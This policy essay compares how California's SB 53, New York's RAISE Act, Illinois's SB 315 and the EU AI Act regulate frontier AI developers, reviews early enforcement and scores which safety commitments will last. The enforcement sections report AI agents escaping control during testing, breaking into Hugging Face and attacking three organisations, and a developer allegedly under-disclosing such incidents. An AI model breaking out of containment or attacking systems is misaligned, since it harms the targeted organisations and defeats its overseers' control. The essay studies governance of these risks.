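California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

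The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The statute doesn't set those thresholds or prescribe any safeguards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as choosing transparency over control.

With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

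New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

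The EU comes closer to requiring a level of safety. Its stricter duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain "adequate" cybersecurity. A developer can't decide what counts as adequate by writing it into a framework. But the Act sets no numerical standard for adequacy, and the EU's code of practice lets developers define which risks they will accept.

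| Law | Start | Does it set a level of safety? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No, developers follow their own frameworks | None required, but developers must describe how they approach it |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Apparently not, developers publish their own frameworks | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Apparently not, developers publish their own frameworks | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
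| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Partly, in general terms | The Commission can evaluate models |

### How a law can reward vaguer promises

Suppose two developers in California each release a model without any outside testing. One promised in its framework that an outside laboratory would test every new model for 30 days before release. The other promised to involve outside experts "where appropriate". Only the first developer has clearly broken the law, so its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording for the next version of its framework.

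The first public dispute under SB 53 was about an unclear sentence in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, against risks such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests.

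OpenAI may well have read its own text in good faith. But if ambiguity is a defence, developers gain from writing unclear promises. The attorney general could answer that defence with two provisions of SB 53. Courts must interpret the statute liberally to serve its purposes, and its good-faith exception protects only statements, not a failure to comply with the framework. A developer that honestly misread its own promise could therefore still be liable, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

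Several things limit the reward for vagueness.

- A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so critics can see which promises it has loosened. The limit is imperfect, because the developer could apparently change a rule, release a model the next day and explain itself four weeks later.
- SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company with a vague framework still can't safely advertise strict testing that it doesn't do.
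- The fines are small. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is less than one day's income, so a company that finds precise rules useful has little financial reason to delete them.
- Vague wording helps less in the EU, where the main duties don't depend on it. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine there of $300 million, or 3%.

California could also insist on more detailed frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists their level of detail among the choices the state makes when implementation begins.

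There is still a good argument for letting developers write the rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic's experience with testing every three months supports this, since a statute requiring that interval would have locked in a bad first guess. The drawback is that a developer can revise a promise that was too strict for its business as easily as one that was technically mistaken.

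### Enforcement so far

No penalty under these laws appears to have become public by early December 2026. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation into the Codex release, and the accusation seems to have had no public result.

SB 53's incident reporting rules failed to cover the most prominent incident of the law's first year. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The statute's definitions suggest why. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

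The same definition makes the theft of model weights reportable only if it causes death or injury. A developer could lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and not have to report it to California, unless another part of the definition applied.

A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request probably reflects both the incident and OpenAI's commercial interest, since a stricter law would also bind competitors and OpenAI would lose less by being careful.

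On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the reported claims rest on older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

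The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations another way, such as by the number of people a statement misled. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, which could cost the company far more. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

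If the state wins, the case will resemble the FTC's AI cases, in which a general ban on deception did more than any AI principle. The suit also shows the value of being able to compel evidence. California had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 emerged only after the state began investigating.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

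The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal research. OpenAI's break-in also came shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, which could give the company another argument. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers would begin only after the testing stage, when these agents escaped.

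### Which promises are likely to last?

The ratings below are inferences from the cases in finance, hiring, data protection and AI development, not measurements. Each commitment gets 2 for a feature it clearly has, 1 for one it partly has and 0 for one it largely lacks.

| Commitment | Binding duty | Clear measure | Responsible authority | Visible breach | Fits commercial interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
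| Published evaluations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Incident reports | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Weight security | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Outside audits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stopping thresholds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Public benefit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same scoring method would have given New York City's bias audits and the effects test in US lending about 5 points each before they lapsed, and the privacy policies of Australian financial firms about 8. This is a weak check on the method because the outcomes were already known, but it suggests that a total of 5 offers little protection against lapsing.

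If commercial interest counted double, the security of model weights would score 8 points, clearly ahead of incident reports. Published evaluations would still rank first, and stopping thresholds would tie with public benefit for last.

*Published evaluations* will very probably last. Anyone can see whether a report appeared with a new model, and good results help sell the model. But the reports may become less detailed, since SB 53 requires only summaries and allows developers to remove trade secrets.

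The duty to file *incident reports* will probably last, but California will receive few of them unless legislators widen the definition of an incident. A report embarrasses the company that files it. Outsiders learn of an incident when it harms another company, as happened at Hugging Face, but may never hear of one that stays inside the lab.

*Weight security* will probably improve in practice, because a developer loses its main asset if someone steals a model. Published promises about it are likely to stay general, so a comparison of frameworks could show weakening while actual protection improves.

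*Outside audits* may be enforced or may lapse. They depend on one state's law, which has not yet taken effect and which Illinois or Congress could postpone or override. If auditors check a developer only against its own framework, vague wording in that framework will also make the audit easier to pass.

*Stopping thresholds* are the most likely of the legally relevant promises to lose force. SB 53 requires a developer to define thresholds and follow its framework, but the developer controls most of what would trigger a stop, as under the Seoul commitments. Companies are likely to delay models by a few weeks again, as OpenAI did with Astra, but much less likely to give up a valuable model for a year while rivals sell similar ones.

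*Alignment research*, which aims to make models reliably pursue the goals people intend, will continue where it makes products easier to control. Promises to devote a set amount of staff or computing power to it will probably lapse quietly as companies reassign those resources, because no law requires a minimum.

*Public benefit* will remain in company documents, as it did in Google's, and stay unenforced.

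### How far does the comparison with banks and employers hold?

Frontier developers are easier to supervise than employers in that there are few of them. METR found only twelve with published safety policies, so a regulator could examine all twelve each year, whereas New York City has to find the employers that use hiring software. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the few large developers as companies, an approach common in financial services and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Such a regulator could examine a developer's security and internal decisions without first defining which models are dangerous.

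SB 53 does not create an examiner of this kind. It has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The attorney general has, however, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires would give the office expertise that the enforcers of New York City's hiring law said they lacked.

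Severe harms from frontier models are also rare, which makes it hard to learn from results. A lender's decisions on 1,500 applicants can reveal a gap in approval rates within months. But suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident every year. The chance that three years pass without one is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. If poor safeguards raised the risk to 4%, it would still be 0.96¹⁵, or about 54%. A regulator would therefore learn little from three years without an accident about whether the developers' safeguards were poor. It would have to check procedures instead, which makes symbolic compliance more likely.

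Much of the evidence will stay secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides only for an anonymous, aggregated annual summary, starting in January 2027. Because there are so few developers, the summary will either reveal little or make the companies easy to guess.

Employees could fill part of the gap, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited SB 53's whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a false safety claim would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

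Governments have interests in frontier AI that they don't have in a bank's credit model. A state that regards a model as a strategic asset will want the developer to protect its weights, which strengthens the prediction for security. It may also want the developer to continue when a threshold would require it to stop. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

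Federal law could also override all the state laws at once. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This could extend the duties nationwide and make them harder for one state to repeal, but it could also stop states from fixing weaknesses such as the narrow incident definition. The effects test in lending is a reason not to rely too heavily on the table's totals, because none of the five features protected it from a change of government.

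A serious accident could make the prediction wrong in the other direction. A single break-in with no reported injuries led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to advocate a stronger version. A worse incident might lead legislators to set stopping thresholds themselves, so developers could no longer raise them to suit their business.

### What would prove the prediction wrong?

The following observations by the end of 2028 would count against it.

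| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Published evaluations last | Two or more leading developers release major models without published risk assessments and face no penalty |
| Incident reporting lasts, though narrowly | Investigators find that developers withheld most of the incidents they had to report, and no authority acts |
| Weight security improves | Inspections or leaks show that most leading developers had weaker controls than in 2026 |
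| Stopping thresholds lose force | A developer withholds a finished model for at least six months because of its own threshold, while a rival sells a comparable one |
| Promises about alignment research lapse | Several developers commit a fixed share of computing power to it and outside auditors confirm that they met the target for two years |
| Public benefit stays unenforced | An authority penalises a developer for failing to deliver a promised benefit |
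| Laws based on developers' own frameworks encourage vagueness | Frameworks published in 2028 contain more promises that an outsider can test than those of 2026 |

The table has no row for outside audits because their total doesn't support a firm prediction. Researchers could check the last row using only published documents. They would count the sentences in each framework that include a number, a date or a specific action, with two people classifying the sentences separately. The first step would be to save the 2026 versions of the frameworks.
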